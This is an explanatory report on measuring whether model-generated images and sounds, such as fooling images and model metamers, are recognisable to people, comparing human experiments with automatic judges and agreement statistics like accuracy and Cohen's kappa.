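# Human judgement and automatic checks of whether model-generated images and sounds are recognisable

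## What is being judged, and how agreement is measured

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "dog", "cat" or "pizza". Researchers can also work backwards from the scores to a picture. A search procedure starts from random pixels and repeatedly makes small changes that raise the score for "dog", until the classifier assigns "dog" with near certainty. The result may look like a dog, or it may look like coloured static or a patch of fur with three noses. Someone has to judge whether each image is recognisable, and researchers with thousands of images would rather have a program do it.

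A *model-generated input* is an image or sound that someone produces by optimising, sampling or selecting until a given model, the *generating model*, responds to it in a chosen way. Researchers make such inputs to see what a network has learned, to find errors in software, to test whether training photographs can be recovered from a network, or to get better pictures from an image generator. An input is *recognisable* if people assign it to the same class as the generating model does.

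### Why the generating model cannot be the judge

The search for a dog picture continues until the classifier gives an image a high score for "dog". The final image therefore has a high score whether it shows a dog or static, so the score cannot be used to tell the two apart. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, evolved images by keeping whichever variant the network scored highest, and reached 99.99% confidence on images they call unrecognisable.

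In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made model metamers, which are inputs optimised to produce the same activations at one stage of a network as a natural image or sound. They counted a metamer as a success only if the network also gave it the same class as the original. The network's correct answers on the metamers are therefore evidence that the optimisation worked, but they provide no information about human perception.

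Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, define the failure for faces that an attacker reconstructs from a face classifier. Let T be the classifier, x a real photograph of the person, x′ the reconstruction and f an ideal judge. The failure occurs when T(x′) = T(x) but f(x′) ≠ f(x), meaning that the classifier gives the same output for both images but the judge does not. The attack searches for an x′ that satisfies T(x′) = T(x), which does not guarantee that f(x′) = f(x).

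Selecting images by a model's score has the same effect as optimising for that score, but weaker. Suppose a program draws 16 images for the prompt "a dog left of a bench" and keeps the one that a scoring model ranks highest. That image may be the best of the 16, or it may be the one the scoring model overrates most. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compares this practice with further training of the image generator. In its main comparisons, no scoring model that a practitioner could use also serves as the judge.

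An outside classifier can also stop being an independent check when images are altered to raise the score it gives. The Inception Score rates a set of generated images from the outputs of a fixed classifier. *A Note on the Inception Score* (2018) reports that images altered directly to raise this score reached 900 out of a possible 1,000, when the best value in the literature was around 10, but looked no more natural than before.

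### Recognisable, valid, label-preserving, realistic

Whether an input counts as recognisable depends on the generating model's label as well as on the input itself. A picture of a dog with a melted muzzle is recognisable if both the model and people label it "dog", but not if the model labelled it "teapot", even when people clearly see a dog.

An input is valid if people can confidently give it some label from the task's set, whether or not it is the expected one. This definition does not take the generating model into account, and it is close to the one in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022). The melted dog is valid for an animal classifier, but a sharp photograph of a car is invalid, even though the classifier will still label it as an animal.

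Label preservation means that people still give a changed input the label of the original. Software testers often start from a handwritten "5", alter it until the classifier under test returns some other digit, and record an error. If the altered image is now a clean "6", it is a valid input but has lost its label, and a classifier that labels it "6" is correct. Riccio and Tonella started all their digit tests from a "5", and they show one that their assessors read as a "1". The clean "6" is also recognisable, because people and the classifier agree on it. Some studies aim for this agreement, but here it makes the image useless as a test.

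An input is realistic if it could pass for a genuine photograph or recording. The melted dog could not, but it is still recognisable. In *Approximating Human Judgment of Generated Image Quality*, Kolchinski, Zhou and colleagues (2019) collected labels only for realism, by having people mark generated faces as "real" or "generated". These people agreed with one another 65.5% of the time for one generator and 58.9% for another. Two people choosing by coin toss would agree 50% of the time. Agreement about what a picture shows need not be this weak.

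### Who or what can judge

The cheapest method is for researchers to judge the images themselves, as Nguyen and colleagues do when they call their images unrecognisable. Other studies use assessors or paid participants. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026), two assessors checked generated test cases. Only 11 of 25 handwritten-digit cases generated without latent regularisation passed. Riccio and Tonella hired 220 people through a crowdsourcing platform.

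An *automatic judge* is any program that decides in place of human judges. It can be another classifier. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now* (2023), for example, uses the word "recognizability" for a score from a network pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It can also be a reconstruction-based detector, a network that learns to compress and rebuild its training images and then rejects any image it rebuilds badly. A third kind is a perceptual distance such as LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look, computed from the features of a trained network. A fourth is a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, so it can be asked "does this picture show a dog?"

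These programs measure different things. An ordinary classifier returns the best label on its list and has no option for "none of these". A reconstruction-based detector measures resemblance to the training data, which is nearer to validity than to recognisability, and it assigns no label. A perceptual distance compares two images, so at most it helps show whether a changed picture still looks like its original. A vision-language model can be given the question in the same form as people, though its answers may still differ from theirs.

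### Forced choice and guessing

Most experiments with people use a *forced choice*, in which the participant must pick one of the listed answers. Feather and colleagues showed an image and then 16 icons, one for each category. A participant who recognises nothing still has to click an icon, and the chance level, or the rate at which such guesses are right, is one in 16 (6.25%). Riccio and Tonella reduced this problem by adding an answer such as "Not a handwritten digit", which lets people call an input invalid.

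The usual correction for guessing rests on a simple picture of the participant. On a share r of the trials he recognises the input and answers correctly. On the rest he guesses and is right with probability c, the chance level. His observed score is then a = r + (1 − r)c, and solving for r gives

r = (a − c)/(1 − c).

Corrected for guessing, a score of 30% in the 16-way choice becomes (0.30 − 0.0625)/0.9375, or about 25%. Feather and colleagues also had listeners pick a spoken word out of 793. Guessing hardly ever succeeds in that task, so 30% would stay at 30% to the nearest percentage point. With two answers, 60% correct becomes 20%.

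The correction makes tasks with different numbers of answers easier to compare, but few psychophysicists would accept the theory it assumes. This is high-threshold theory, which holds that an observer either detects a stimulus or has to guess. *Signal Detection Theoretic Estimates of the Murine Absolute Visual Threshold*, a study of vision in mice, presents the same formula, rearranged, as that theory's method. Morales, Chiang and Lau (2015) set out the case against the theory in *Controlling for performance capacity confounds in neuroimaging studies of conscious awareness*. Its rival, signal detection theory, holds that every stimulus produces an internal response of some strength, mixed with noise, and that the observer compares this response with a criterion. The two theories make different predictions about what happens when observers become more willing to say "yes". In a plot of correct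 detections against false alarms, high-threshold theory predicts a straight line and signal detection theory a curve, and most data from human vision follow the curve.

This matters in practice for generated images. Suppose that four of the 16 categories are four-legged animals, and that an image looks only vaguely four-legged. Participants who pick at random among the four will choose "dog" 25% of the time. The correction lowers this to 20%, as if one participant in five had recognised a dog, although nobody did.

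Chance level is also only an average. In *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry*, Steffens, Steffens and Marcrum (2020) calculated how much scores from pure guessing vary around it. In a hearing test with 20 trials and four possible answers in each, the average is 25%, but by their probabilities a guesser scores 40% or better about one time in ten. They also use scores far below chance to detect patients who feign hearing loss. With generated images, such scores would suggest that people consistently see some other class.

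With enough trials, even a tiny excess over chance becomes statistically significant, but that does not make the input recognisable. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018), an image shows above-chance agreement if participants choose it as the match more than 12.5% of the time. An image chosen 15% of the time would pass, though its score after the correction for guessing is about 3%.

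### False positives, false negatives and accuracy

When a program replaces people, their verdict serves as the reference. A *false positive* (FP) is an input that the automatic judge accepts and people reject. A *false negative* (FN) is one that the judge rejects and people accept. If TP and TN count the inputs that both accept and both reject, accuracy is the share of matching verdicts:

accuracy = (TP + TN)/(TP + TN + FP + FN).

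In an invented example, a generator produces 1,000 inputs, of which people call 950 valid and 50 invalid. One program accepts every input without examining it. A second program accepts 900 of the valid inputs and rejects 40 of the invalid ones.

| Program | TP | FP | FN | TN | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 950 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 95% |
| Selective | 900 | 10 | 50 | 40 | 94% |

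The program that accepts every input has the higher accuracy, even though it stops no invalid inputs and the selective program stops four in five. The first program's 95% accuracy is the base rate, the share of inputs that people call valid, and would fall to 60% with a generator whose outputs people accept 60% of the time. Riccio and Tonella got a very similar result on ImageNet. Their two validators accepted every image, so both scored 90% on one generator's output and 60% on another's, the same shares that people had called valid.

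A "false-positive rate" needs a stated denominator. The selective program accepts 10 of the 50 invalid inputs, which is 20% of the invalid inputs but only about 1% of the 910 inputs it accepts. The 20% describes only how the program treats invalid inputs, while the 1% also depends on how many of the generator's outputs are valid. If only half of the 1,000 inputs were valid and the program accepted each kind at the same rate as before, about 17% of the inputs it accepted would be invalid. A judge that lets through few invalid inputs from one generator can therefore be a poor filter for another generator's output.

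### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* derives the general form by counting. Two raters sort N cases and agree on some of them, partly by luck. Remove the lucky agreements from the agreements and from the total, and divide one remainder by the other. In proportions, with p for the observed agreement and e for the agreement expected by chance, this is

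kappa = (p − e)/(1 − e).

This is the same as the correction for guessing, except that the chance level, e, has to be estimated. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* gives several ways to estimate it. One assumes that each rater tosses a fair coin, so e is always 0.5. Cohen's version assumes that each rater tosses a biased coin, which lands on "yes" as often as that rater says "yes".

For the program that accepts everything, e is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95. Its observed agreement is also 0.95, so kappa is zero. For the selective program, which accepts 91% of the inputs, e is 0.95 × 0.91 + 0.05 × 0.09 = 0.869, and kappa is 0.54. Kappa sensibly ranks the selective program higher, which accuracy did not.

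Kappa can be low despite high agreement when one answer dominates, a weakness that *High Agreement and High Prevalence* treats as a paradox. In an example from *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, two examiners agree on 53 of 60 eyes, or 88%. If they agree on "yes" for 52 eyes and "no" for one, kappa is 0.18. If they agree on "yes" for 27 and "no" for 26, it is 0.77. Similarly, when the selective program is moved to the set in which half the inputs are valid, its accuracy drops from 94% to 87% but its kappa rises from 0.54 to 0.75. Kappas from studies with different base rates are therefore hard to compare, and readers need to see the raw agreement as well. Bhatnagar reports both for people who decided whether images were correct. One pair of labellers agreed on 98 of 100 images (kappa 0.95), and another pair agreed on 93 of a different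 100 (kappa 0.84). Those figures imply a chance agreement somewhere near 0.6, so neither answer dominated.

Kappa also stays the same when the two raters are exchanged. If the selective program's errors were swapped, so that it made 50 false positives and 10 false negatives, its accuracy and kappa would not change. But it would accept 50 of 90 invalid inputs, or 56%, instead of 20%.

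## Fooling images: the answer depends on the question put to people

Nguyen and colleagues called their evolved pictures "fooling images" because a network labels them with near certainty as objects that, in the researchers' view, people do not see in them. Two groups of psychologists later showed these pictures to hundreds of participants. One group concluded that people can decipher them and the other that people mostly cannot. Much of the difference comes from which answers each group let participants choose from and how it counted their responses.

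### How the images were made, and who called them unrecognisable

Nguyen and colleagues used two networks, AlexNet, which sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and LeNet, which classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Their program kept the highest-scoring image so far for each class. At each step it copied one of these images at random, altered the copy at random and ran it through the network. If the copy scored higher for any class than that class's current image, it replaced that image.

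The program stored images in two ways. In the direct encoding, every pixel has its own number, and the results look like television static. In the indirect encoding, a small network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, which favours symmetry and repetition. Visitors to the website PicBreeder had already used the indirect encoding to breed pictures that both they and an ImageNet network could name, so recognisable results were possible, and the researchers write that they had hoped for them.

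With digits, both encodings reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations. On ImageNet, the direct encoding had a median of only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although 45 classes had an image at 99% or more. The indirect encoding reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations. AlexNet's median confidence on real photographs that it classifies correctly is 86.7%, so a confidence threshold would do little to separate those photographs from the indirectly encoded images.

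A third method, gradient ascent, calculates how to change each pixel to raise the score for a class. Starting from the average ImageNet image plus a little noise, it also reached 99.99% confidence with mostly unrecognisable images. Adding a penalty that shrinks pixel values at every step made the images more recognisable and lowered the average confidence slightly, to 98.6%.

The authors judged for themselves that the images were "unrecognizable", but they qualify the title's claim in the text. They note that the "starfish" has the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and that the "baseball" has red stitching on white. In their view, a person who did not know the label would not guess it, but a person who did could often see which features suggested it. A few images, such as the "chain-link fence", do resemble their class. Their explanation is that a classifier only learns to tell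 classes apart, so the search needs to produce only the features that distinguish a class from the others, not a whole object.

### Guessing the machine's label

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone started from the difference between coming up with a label and seeing why a given label might fit. They told participants about a machine that names pictures and sometimes gives surprising answers, and asked them to guess its answer. They recruited 200 people online for each experiment except the last, for which they recruited 400. They excluded anyone who did not finish or whose median response took less than a second.

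They mainly reported how many participants and how many images scored above chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, later computed the average agreement from the same data. The table gives both measures.

| Experiment | Participants | Images | Answers offered | Chance | Mean agreement | Participants above chance | Images above chance |
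|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 185 | 48 indirectly encoded fooling images | Machine's label or a random other | 50% | 74% | 98% | 94% |
| 2 | 181 | The same 48 | Machine's first or second choice | 50% | 62% | 91% | 71% |
| 3a | 161 | The same 48 | All 48 labels | 2% | 10% | 88% | 79% |
| 3b | 174 | The same 48 | All 48 labels, asked "What is this?" | 2% | 10% | 90% | 81% |
| 4 | 167 | 8 static images | Which of the 8 images fits a label | 12.5% | 29% | 81% | 100% |
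| 5 | 164 | 100 altered digits | The nine other digits | 11% | 16% | 89% | 73% |
| 6 | 195 | 22 photographs with a patch of noise | Machine's label or a random other | 50% | 73% | 87% | 100% |
| 7 | 368 | 106 textured 3D objects | Machine's label or a random other | 50% | 60% | 83% | 78% |

In Experiment 1, a participant might see a round golden blob and choose between "bagel" and "pinwheel". Zhou and Firestone saw that colour alone could decide such a choice, so in Experiment 2 participants chose between AlexNet's first- and second-ranked labels, for instance "bagel" and "pretzel". Experiments 3a and 3b showed all 48 labels at once. In 3a, the machine's label was among the five most popular human answers for 63% of the images, against 10.4% by chance. Experiment 3b asked what the picture was without mentioning a machine, and the results were almost the same.

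Experiment 4 reversed the task. Participants saw a label with five photographs of that class and picked the best match from eight static images, all visible on every trial. Accuracy rose over the session, which the paper attributes to practice. Elimination could also raise accuracy, because participants who have already matched some images have fewer left to choose from.

The last three experiments test whether people can guess a network's error, not whether they recognise the image. An altered "4" that a network classifies as "7" still looks like a "4", but the instructions did not allow participants to give that answer. A participant who chooses "7" has guessed the network's error, but that does not make the image recognisable as a "7" in the sense used here.

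Zhou and Firestone conclude that human intuition is a better guide to a machine's mistakes than people had assumed. They do not claim that participants spontaneously recognised the images, and they think it unlikely that anyone could name the classes without some idea of the options. They also distinguish looking *like* something from looking *to be* that thing. For example, a cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. Neither a classifier's output nor a participant's forced-choice answer can show this difference.

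### What the 90% counts

Figures such as "88% of participants" measure how many people agreed with the machine more often than chance, but are easy to misread as the rate of agreement. In Experiment 3a, participants chose from 48 labels for each of 48 images, so guessing gives one match on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as above chance, plus half of those with exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that if participants guessed at random, about 26% would get two or more matches and 37% exactly one, giving 26 + 37/2, or about 45%. The observed 88% is far above that, but a participant can count towards it while disagreeing with the machine on 46 of 48 images. None of the 335 participants in Experiments 3a and 3b agreed with the machine on half the images.

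Agreement also varied widely between images, which the average does not show. In the reanalysis, agreement on 21 of the 48 images was at or below chance, while a few images, such as the chain-link fence, plainly depict their class. The machine's label was the most common human answer for only 12 images in Experiment 3a and 10 in Experiment 3b. About a quarter of these images are therefore recognisable, if "recognisable" means that more people choose the machine's class than any other.

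Experiments 1 and 3a used the same images and the same 48 labels, but their scores, corrected for guessing, were 48% and 8%. Some of the gap may come from haste, since Firestone has remarked that participants often answered the 48-way question in a few seconds, too fast to have read every label. But partial knowledge would produce such a gap even if participants took their time. Someone who can tell only that a picture is round and golden can reject "pinwheel" when it is the only alternative, but would still have several candidates left among 48 labels.

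### Other labels and other images

Dujmović and colleagues tested this explanation in five experiments with 200 participants each. In the first, participants labelled ten of the fooling images. One group chose between the machine's label and three random ones, and the other between the machine's label and three rivals chosen to share a visible feature with the image. For example, the rivals for a fluorescent orange curve that AlexNet labels "volcano" were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Participants chose the machine's label 49.8% of the time against random labels and 28.5% of the time against the rivals. Chance was 25% in both cases. The network had given its label more than 99% confidence with all 1,000 classes available. Experiment 2 of the earlier study had also used a close rival, but Dujmović and colleagues object that when a network gives one label 99% confidence, its second-ranked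 label need not be the one that tempts people most.

The second experiment changed the images. The evolutionary search had produced five images per class, and 100 people picked the ones that looked most and least like the class. New participants then chose between the class label and random labels. They scored well above chance on the most similar images and significantly below chance on the least similar, although the network was equally confident about both sets.

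In the third experiment, participants chose among ten labels for all four kinds of image that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved. Agreement was 26% for the ImageNet images, barely above the 10% chance level for indirectly encoded digits, and at chance for directly encoded digits.

For the fourth, the researchers used a gradient method to make new static images that AlexNet or a newer network, ResNet-18, classified with over 99% confidence. Participants saw three of these images beside five photographs of one class and had to pick the image that matched. They performed at chance, and no single image did significantly better. Other images that look like static can be easier to match. In a similar task in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, participants scored 29% on eight static images, where chance was 12.5%. Those images were made with an evolutionary algorithm, and the paper reports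 that a faint central "object" was visible in them on close inspection.

The fifth experiment is the most relevant to automatic judges. A natural way to screen out fooling images is to check them with a second network. Nguyen and colleagues had found that AlexNet gave the same top label to only 21% of the images evolved for GoogLeNet, a network of a different design, so this check would have rejected most of them. It rejects fewer when the images are evolved to pass it. When Nguyen and colleagues evolved images using the average score of three networks, the images still reached at least 90% confidence for 231 classes.

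Dujmović and colleagues selected 20 evolved images on which at least nine of ten networks agreed. They asked 20 people to write down three names for each image, and used these names to choose rival labels from ImageNet. Participants then picked the machine's label significantly less often than chance. Two networks drawn at random agreed on a label more than 90% of the time, but a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time. A panel of ten classifiers would therefore have accepted images that people reject when given these options. The first author had removed images that simply showed their class, which lowers the human score, so the 10% applies only to images that already looked wrong, not to everything ten networks would accept.

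### What survives of each position

Firestone reviewed the reply by Dujmović and colleagues for the journal *eLife*, which printed his comments alongside it. His main defence is that he and Zhou set out to refute one claim, that the images are "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". He compares this to claiming that a diet is totally ineffective, which is false if 95% of dieters lose some weight, even though that figure doesn't show how much they lost. He also reports that Nguyen wrote to him and Zhou that the "totally unrecognizable" phrase "might have been an overstatement".

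He is right about this. Even in the reanalysis, average agreement is above chance in all eight experiments. The images therefore carry some information people can use, but that does not make them recognisable.

Firestone also objects that the researchers picked rival labels that looked good to them and then found that they looked good to other people, which he calls almost a form of "double-dipping". The 28.5% does underestimate how well people do with typical alternatives, but close rivals are the fair test of recognisability. If people prefer "table lamp" to "volcano", they do not assign the picture to the class "volcano", however the researchers chose the rival label. His complaint about hand-picked images was stronger against the version he reviewed, in which the researchers had chosen the best and worst images themselves. The published version has the poll of 100 people. He also makes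 the smaller point that participants avoided the label "lesser panda", but perhaps only because they know the animal as a red panda, which matters for anyone who uses ImageNet's labels.

He accepts that people performed at chance in the fourth experiment, and would attribute their failure to recognise the class to the limits of human eyesight, which cannot resolve patterns that a network receives as exact numbers. Dujmović and colleagues doubt that acuity is the main cause of such disagreements between people and networks. The same algorithm made some images that people could match and some that they could not, and other researchers have fooled networks by changing an object's colour or pose, which anyone can see.

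The reply cannot support a general claim that people fail on fooling images. *Humans Cannot Decipher Adversarial Images* (2019), an earlier conference paper by the same authors, describes agreement ranging from well below chance to well above it, depending on the choice of images and labels.

### One image under five questions

An invented example shows how much the question alone can change the result. Suppose AlexNet labels a round golden blob "bagel", and 100 people look at it. Ten of the 48 available labels, including "bagel", fit something round and golden equally well. People can tell which ten these are but have no preference among them.

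| Question | Choose "bagel" | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| "What is this?", answered in their own words | 3% | – |
| "Bagel" or a random label from the other 47 | 90% | 81% |
| "Bagel" or "pretzel" | 50% | 0% |
| All 48 labels | 10% | 8% |
| All 48 labels and "none of these" | 2% | – |

In free naming, most people write "a spiral" or "the sun", and three write "bagel". When people choose between "bagel" and one other label, the result depends on the other label. Of the 47 possible alternatives, 38 do not fit the picture, so everyone chooses "bagel" over them, and nine fit, so half choose "bagel". The average share for "bagel" is therefore (38 + 4.5)/47, or 90%. If the alternative is "pretzel", which also fits, the share is half. When all 48 labels are offered, participants spread evenly over the ten that fit. In the last row, people can also say that the picture shows none of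 these things. Suppose that 80 do so and the other 20 spread over the same ten labels.

The image and what people see in it are the same in every row. Whether it counts as recognisable depends on the question people are asked and the share of them who must agree. If most people must choose the machine's class, the blob passes only in the second row. An automatic judge that accepts it would be correct under the second row's question but would make a false positive under free naming. The judge's measured error rate therefore depends partly on the task researchers gave people.

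Free naming and "none of these" come closest to testing what a user of the images wants to know, which is whether people would assign the class without a prompt. In free naming, someone has to decide whether "doughnut" counts as "bagel". With a "none" button, participants set their own standards, and cautious people will press it more often. A choice between two labels is better suited to finding out whether an image carries any trace of its class. When the other label is chosen at random, a low score is strong evidence that an image is not recognisable, but a high score is weak evidence that it is.

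### Tests from 2025 and 2026

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) explain that they moved away from unrecognisable images because a classifier learns to tell classes of objects apart, not to tell objects from patterns that show nothing. Its confidence about static is therefore only indirect evidence of where it draws the line between a lion and a dog. They instead searched the inputs of BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet photographs, for those that produce pictures two classifiers label differently. All four of their classifiers had undergone adversarial training, which teaches a network to keep its label when someone changes the pixels slightly.

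Sixty people judged the resulting 1,008 images, with ten people judging each image. They chose between the two classifiers' labels and marked each choice as "certain", "hesitating" or "guessing". Each classifier matched individual answers 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on images designed to make it disagree with another classifier. The majority answer among the other participants matched those individual answers 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

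The scores near 50% are weak evidence against the four classifiers, because their average had to be about 50% whatever people chose. Each image was made to split two classifiers, so every answer agreed with exactly one of them. The informative result is that no classifier stood out even though people largely agreed with one another. Seventeen other robust classifiers, which had no part in making the images, matched participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants matched each other 81.3% of the time. An outside classifier therefore predicts human choices here, though clearly less well than another person does. Because participants had no "neither" button, their agreement shows that they leaned the same way between two labels, not that they would have named either class.

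*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) includes a "cannot tell" button alongside the dataset's labels in its test for people. Borji takes images that a network classifies correctly and changes them heavily without changing the network's label. Work on reconstructed faces formally describes this failure as a Type I adversarial example. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the images become coloured noise, but the network still classifies them with 100% accuracy and almost full confidence. No participant sees the same original at two levels of change.

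So far only five people have taken the test. Borji reports that their results support a gap between people and the network, but that five people are too few to show whether the structure of the changes matters or only their size. His main figures come from substitutes, chiefly a second, separately trained network, whose accuracy fell to 48.5% at the largest change. Random noise of the same size lowered it to about 15%. He presents these figures as stand-ins for human data, not as a replacement. The second network had no "cannot tell" option and had to choose one of ten labels, so its 48.5% may be well above the share of people who would name the object.

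Some recent work does not ask people about an image's class. *SCOOTER* (2025) has participants rate on a scale how modified an image looks, on the grounds that a forced choice between "modified" and "unmodified" is less informative. These ratings measure something closer to realism than to recognisability.

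## Model metamers: other networks as stand-ins for people

The panel of ten classifiers was a poor substitute for people on fooling images, but Dujmović and colleagues had chosen those images because the classifiers agreed on them. Networks may be better substitutes when the images have not been optimised or selected to get a particular response from them. The best evidence for this comes from model metamers. Feather and colleagues tested people and other networks on the metamers of more than 40 networks, and found that the two sets of scores were correlated.

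### Making a metamer

People recognise a dog from the front or the side, in sun or in shade. A network trained to name objects must also treat these different images alike. Researchers call this an invariance, and neuroscientists who use networks as models of sight and hearing hope that the networks have the same invariances as people. A metamer tests this by producing the same activations as a natural image at some stage of the network, while being free to differ from it in every other way.

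The procedure starts from a photograph or a two-second clip of speech. The researchers run it through the network and record A, the list of activations at one stage. They then run white noise (random pixels or a random waveform) through the same network and record its activations A′ at the same stage. The mismatch is

‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖,

where the bars stand for the length of a list of numbers treated as a vector. A mismatch of 0 is a perfect match, and at 1 the error is as large as the activations themselves.

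Gradient descent then changes all the pixels slightly to lower the mismatch, and repeats this for 24,000 steps while the network stays fixed. The maximum step size halves every 3,000 steps, so the last steps make only fine corrections. Starting from white noise avoids a bias towards any class. For the same reason, the researchers left out the smoothness penalties that others add to the mismatch. These penalties can make the result look more natural to people without any change in the network.

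Many layers replace negative values with zero, and a unit stuck at zero gives gradient descent no information about which way to change the pixels. White noise leaves many units in this state. The researchers therefore calculated the gradient at the layer they were matching as if negative values had not been replaced with zero.

A match at one stage carries over to all later stages, because each stage computes its output from the one before. Activations at earlier stages can still differ. Metamers from the first stages usually look or sound much like the original, since the network has discarded little information by then. By the last stages it has discarded so much that very different images can produce the same activations.

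A metamer's activations never match the original's exactly, so the researchers set two criteria for success. First, the match had to fall outside the chance distribution, which they built from a million random pairs of training images or sounds, on each of three measures: two kinds of correlation and the ratio of signal to error. Second, the network had to give the metamer the same class as the original. Very few metamers passed the first criterion and failed the second, and the researchers think later studies could drop the second.

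### Why people had to name the object

The classical test of a metamer, from research on colour vision, is whether people can tell two stimuli apart. Feather and colleagues decided against it because people can use any difference to do this. Someone may tell two pictures of a dog apart by the grass in the background, which a network does not need in order to name the dog. Nearly every network would fail such a test because it discards information its task does not require.

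They instead asked whether people put the metamer in the same class as the original, which is how this report defines recognisability. This test is more lenient than asking whether people can tell the two apart, since anyone who cannot recognise a metamer can certainly tell it from the original.

The test can also be too lenient. A network that just copied its input would pass perfectly, because its only metamer of a photograph of a dog is the photograph itself. A high score can therefore mean either that the metamer is indistinguishable from the original or that it looks different but still shows a dog.

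### What people recognised

The researchers made metamers from 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories, and from 400 speech clips, each with a different word in the middle. They ran 12 experiments with images and six with sounds, and aimed for 20 participants in each experiment. For the image experiments, they had calculated in a pilot study that 18 participants would be enough to detect the smallest difference they cared about.

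Participants saw an image for 300 milliseconds, then a noise pattern for another 300, and then clicked one of 16 icons. In the sound experiments they typed the word they had heard, and the program accepted only the 793 words on its list. Each participant was given only one version of each photograph or clip, so nobody could identify a metamer by remembering its original.

The researchers recruited all participants online and screened them strictly. Of 417 people who began the image study, 341 passed a 12-trial test and went on to the main experiment. The analysis includes the 270 who then got at least 15 of 16 very easy trials right. In the sound study, 120 of 377 people remained after screening, and 153 of those removed had failed a test for whether they were wearing headphones. In earlier laboratory sessions, people recognised 89% of unaltered photographs and 86% of unaltered words, and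 the online participants did about as well.

For ten image networks trained in standard ways, recognition of the metamers fell from stage to stage and was close to chance by the last. Many late-stage metamers look like noise. Poor optimisation does not explain the drop in recognition, because the activations generally matched well and the small differences in match did not predict recognition.

A score near chance could also result from a consistent mistake, such as everyone taking the cats for dogs. To check for this, the researchers split the participants into halves and compared their wrong answers. For late stages, the two halves agreed no more than expected by chance, so these metamers seem to carry no usable information about the category.

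Both speech networks gave a similar result, and their late-stage metamers sound like noise. The result was also similar for image networks trained without class labels, which learned to produce similar activations for different crops of the same picture. Nguyen and colleagues had argued that fooling images arise because a classifier only needs to tell classes apart. This cannot fully explain metamers, because these image networks were not trained to tell classes apart.

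Adversarial training made metamers more recognisable for all five image networks in the main comparison, while training with random changes of the same size did not. For speech networks, it helped in four of five comparisons when the researchers altered the waveform during training. It helped more when they altered the cochleagram, a record of the energy at each frequency over time. But metamers from the late stages of every network were still less recognisable than natural images and sounds.

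The authors warn that the 16-way choice inflates the image scores, since people can beat chance even on severely distorted images. As with the fooling images, people can use partial knowledge to rule out some of the answers. This helps much less in the word task, where many of the 793 words would remain. The image scores therefore probably overstate how many people would name the object without a list.

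### Why looking at examples was not enough

Feather and colleagues looked at or listened to examples before every full experiment. The largest effects were obvious, but natural images and sounds vary so much that the researchers could not be sure how an experiment would turn out. They call controlled experiments essential and note that most network visualisation studies have not systematically measured recognition.

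Looking at a few examples is enough to tell a stage that produces static from one that produces dogs. It takes more examples to show whether people recognise 40% of one network's metamers and 55% of another's. Differences of that size matter when researchers compare improved versions of a network, so an automatic judge is worth having only if it can do better than a quick look.

### Other networks as judges

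The researchers then tested other networks on the same metamers. They took each of 29 image networks in turn as the generating model and averaged the accuracy of all the other image networks on its metamers. They did the same with 17 speech networks.

The researchers gave the image networks nearly the same forced choice as people. Of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, 231 belong to one of the 16 categories, and the researchers took the highest-scoring of these as the network's answer. Neither the networks nor the participants had a "none of these" option. The speech networks had a label for "no speech" in addition to the 793 words.

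For each stage of each generating network, the researchers calculated the average accuracy of people and the average accuracy of the other networks. This gave 219 pairs of averages for images and 144 for sounds. Spearman's rank correlation, which equals 1 if both averages put the stages in the same order, was at least 0.86 for both images and sounds, and the higher value was 0.94.

They explain this by proposing that a network has two kinds of invariance. Some, such as invariance to lighting, come with the task and are shared by people and networks. Others are specific to one network. Late-stage metamers of a standard network differ from their originals mostly in ways to which only that network is invariant, so neither people nor other networks recognise them. Adversarial training seems to remove some of these network-specific invariances rather than just replace them with new ones, because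 it makes the metamers more recognisable to other networks.

The authors suggest that other networks could therefore screen the metamers of new models efficiently. But their explanation also implies that if networks share an invariance with one another but not with people, the screening networks will accept metamers that people reject. The ten classifiers that agreed on fooling images show that networks do share such invariances.

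The speech networks may be an example. Other networks recognised metamers of the standard speech network better than metamers of its visual counterpart. The researchers suspect this is because all the speech networks have a simulated cochlea as their first stage. If that stage discards something people can hear, none of the networks can detect that it is missing. The image networks had no common first stage, but most were variants of AlexNet or ResNet50, so using 28 of them provides far fewer than 28 independent checks.

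### What the correlation can support

The correlation compares stages, not individual images, so a judge can accurately predict how many of a stage's metamers people will recognise without predicting which ones. In an invented example, three stages yield 100 metamers each, and people and a panel of networks both recognise 90, 50 and 10 of them, respectively. Within each stage, however, whether the panel recognises a metamer is unrelated to whether people do.

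| Stage | Both accept | Only the panel accepts | Only people accept | Both reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Middle | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Late | 1 | 9 | 9 | 81 |

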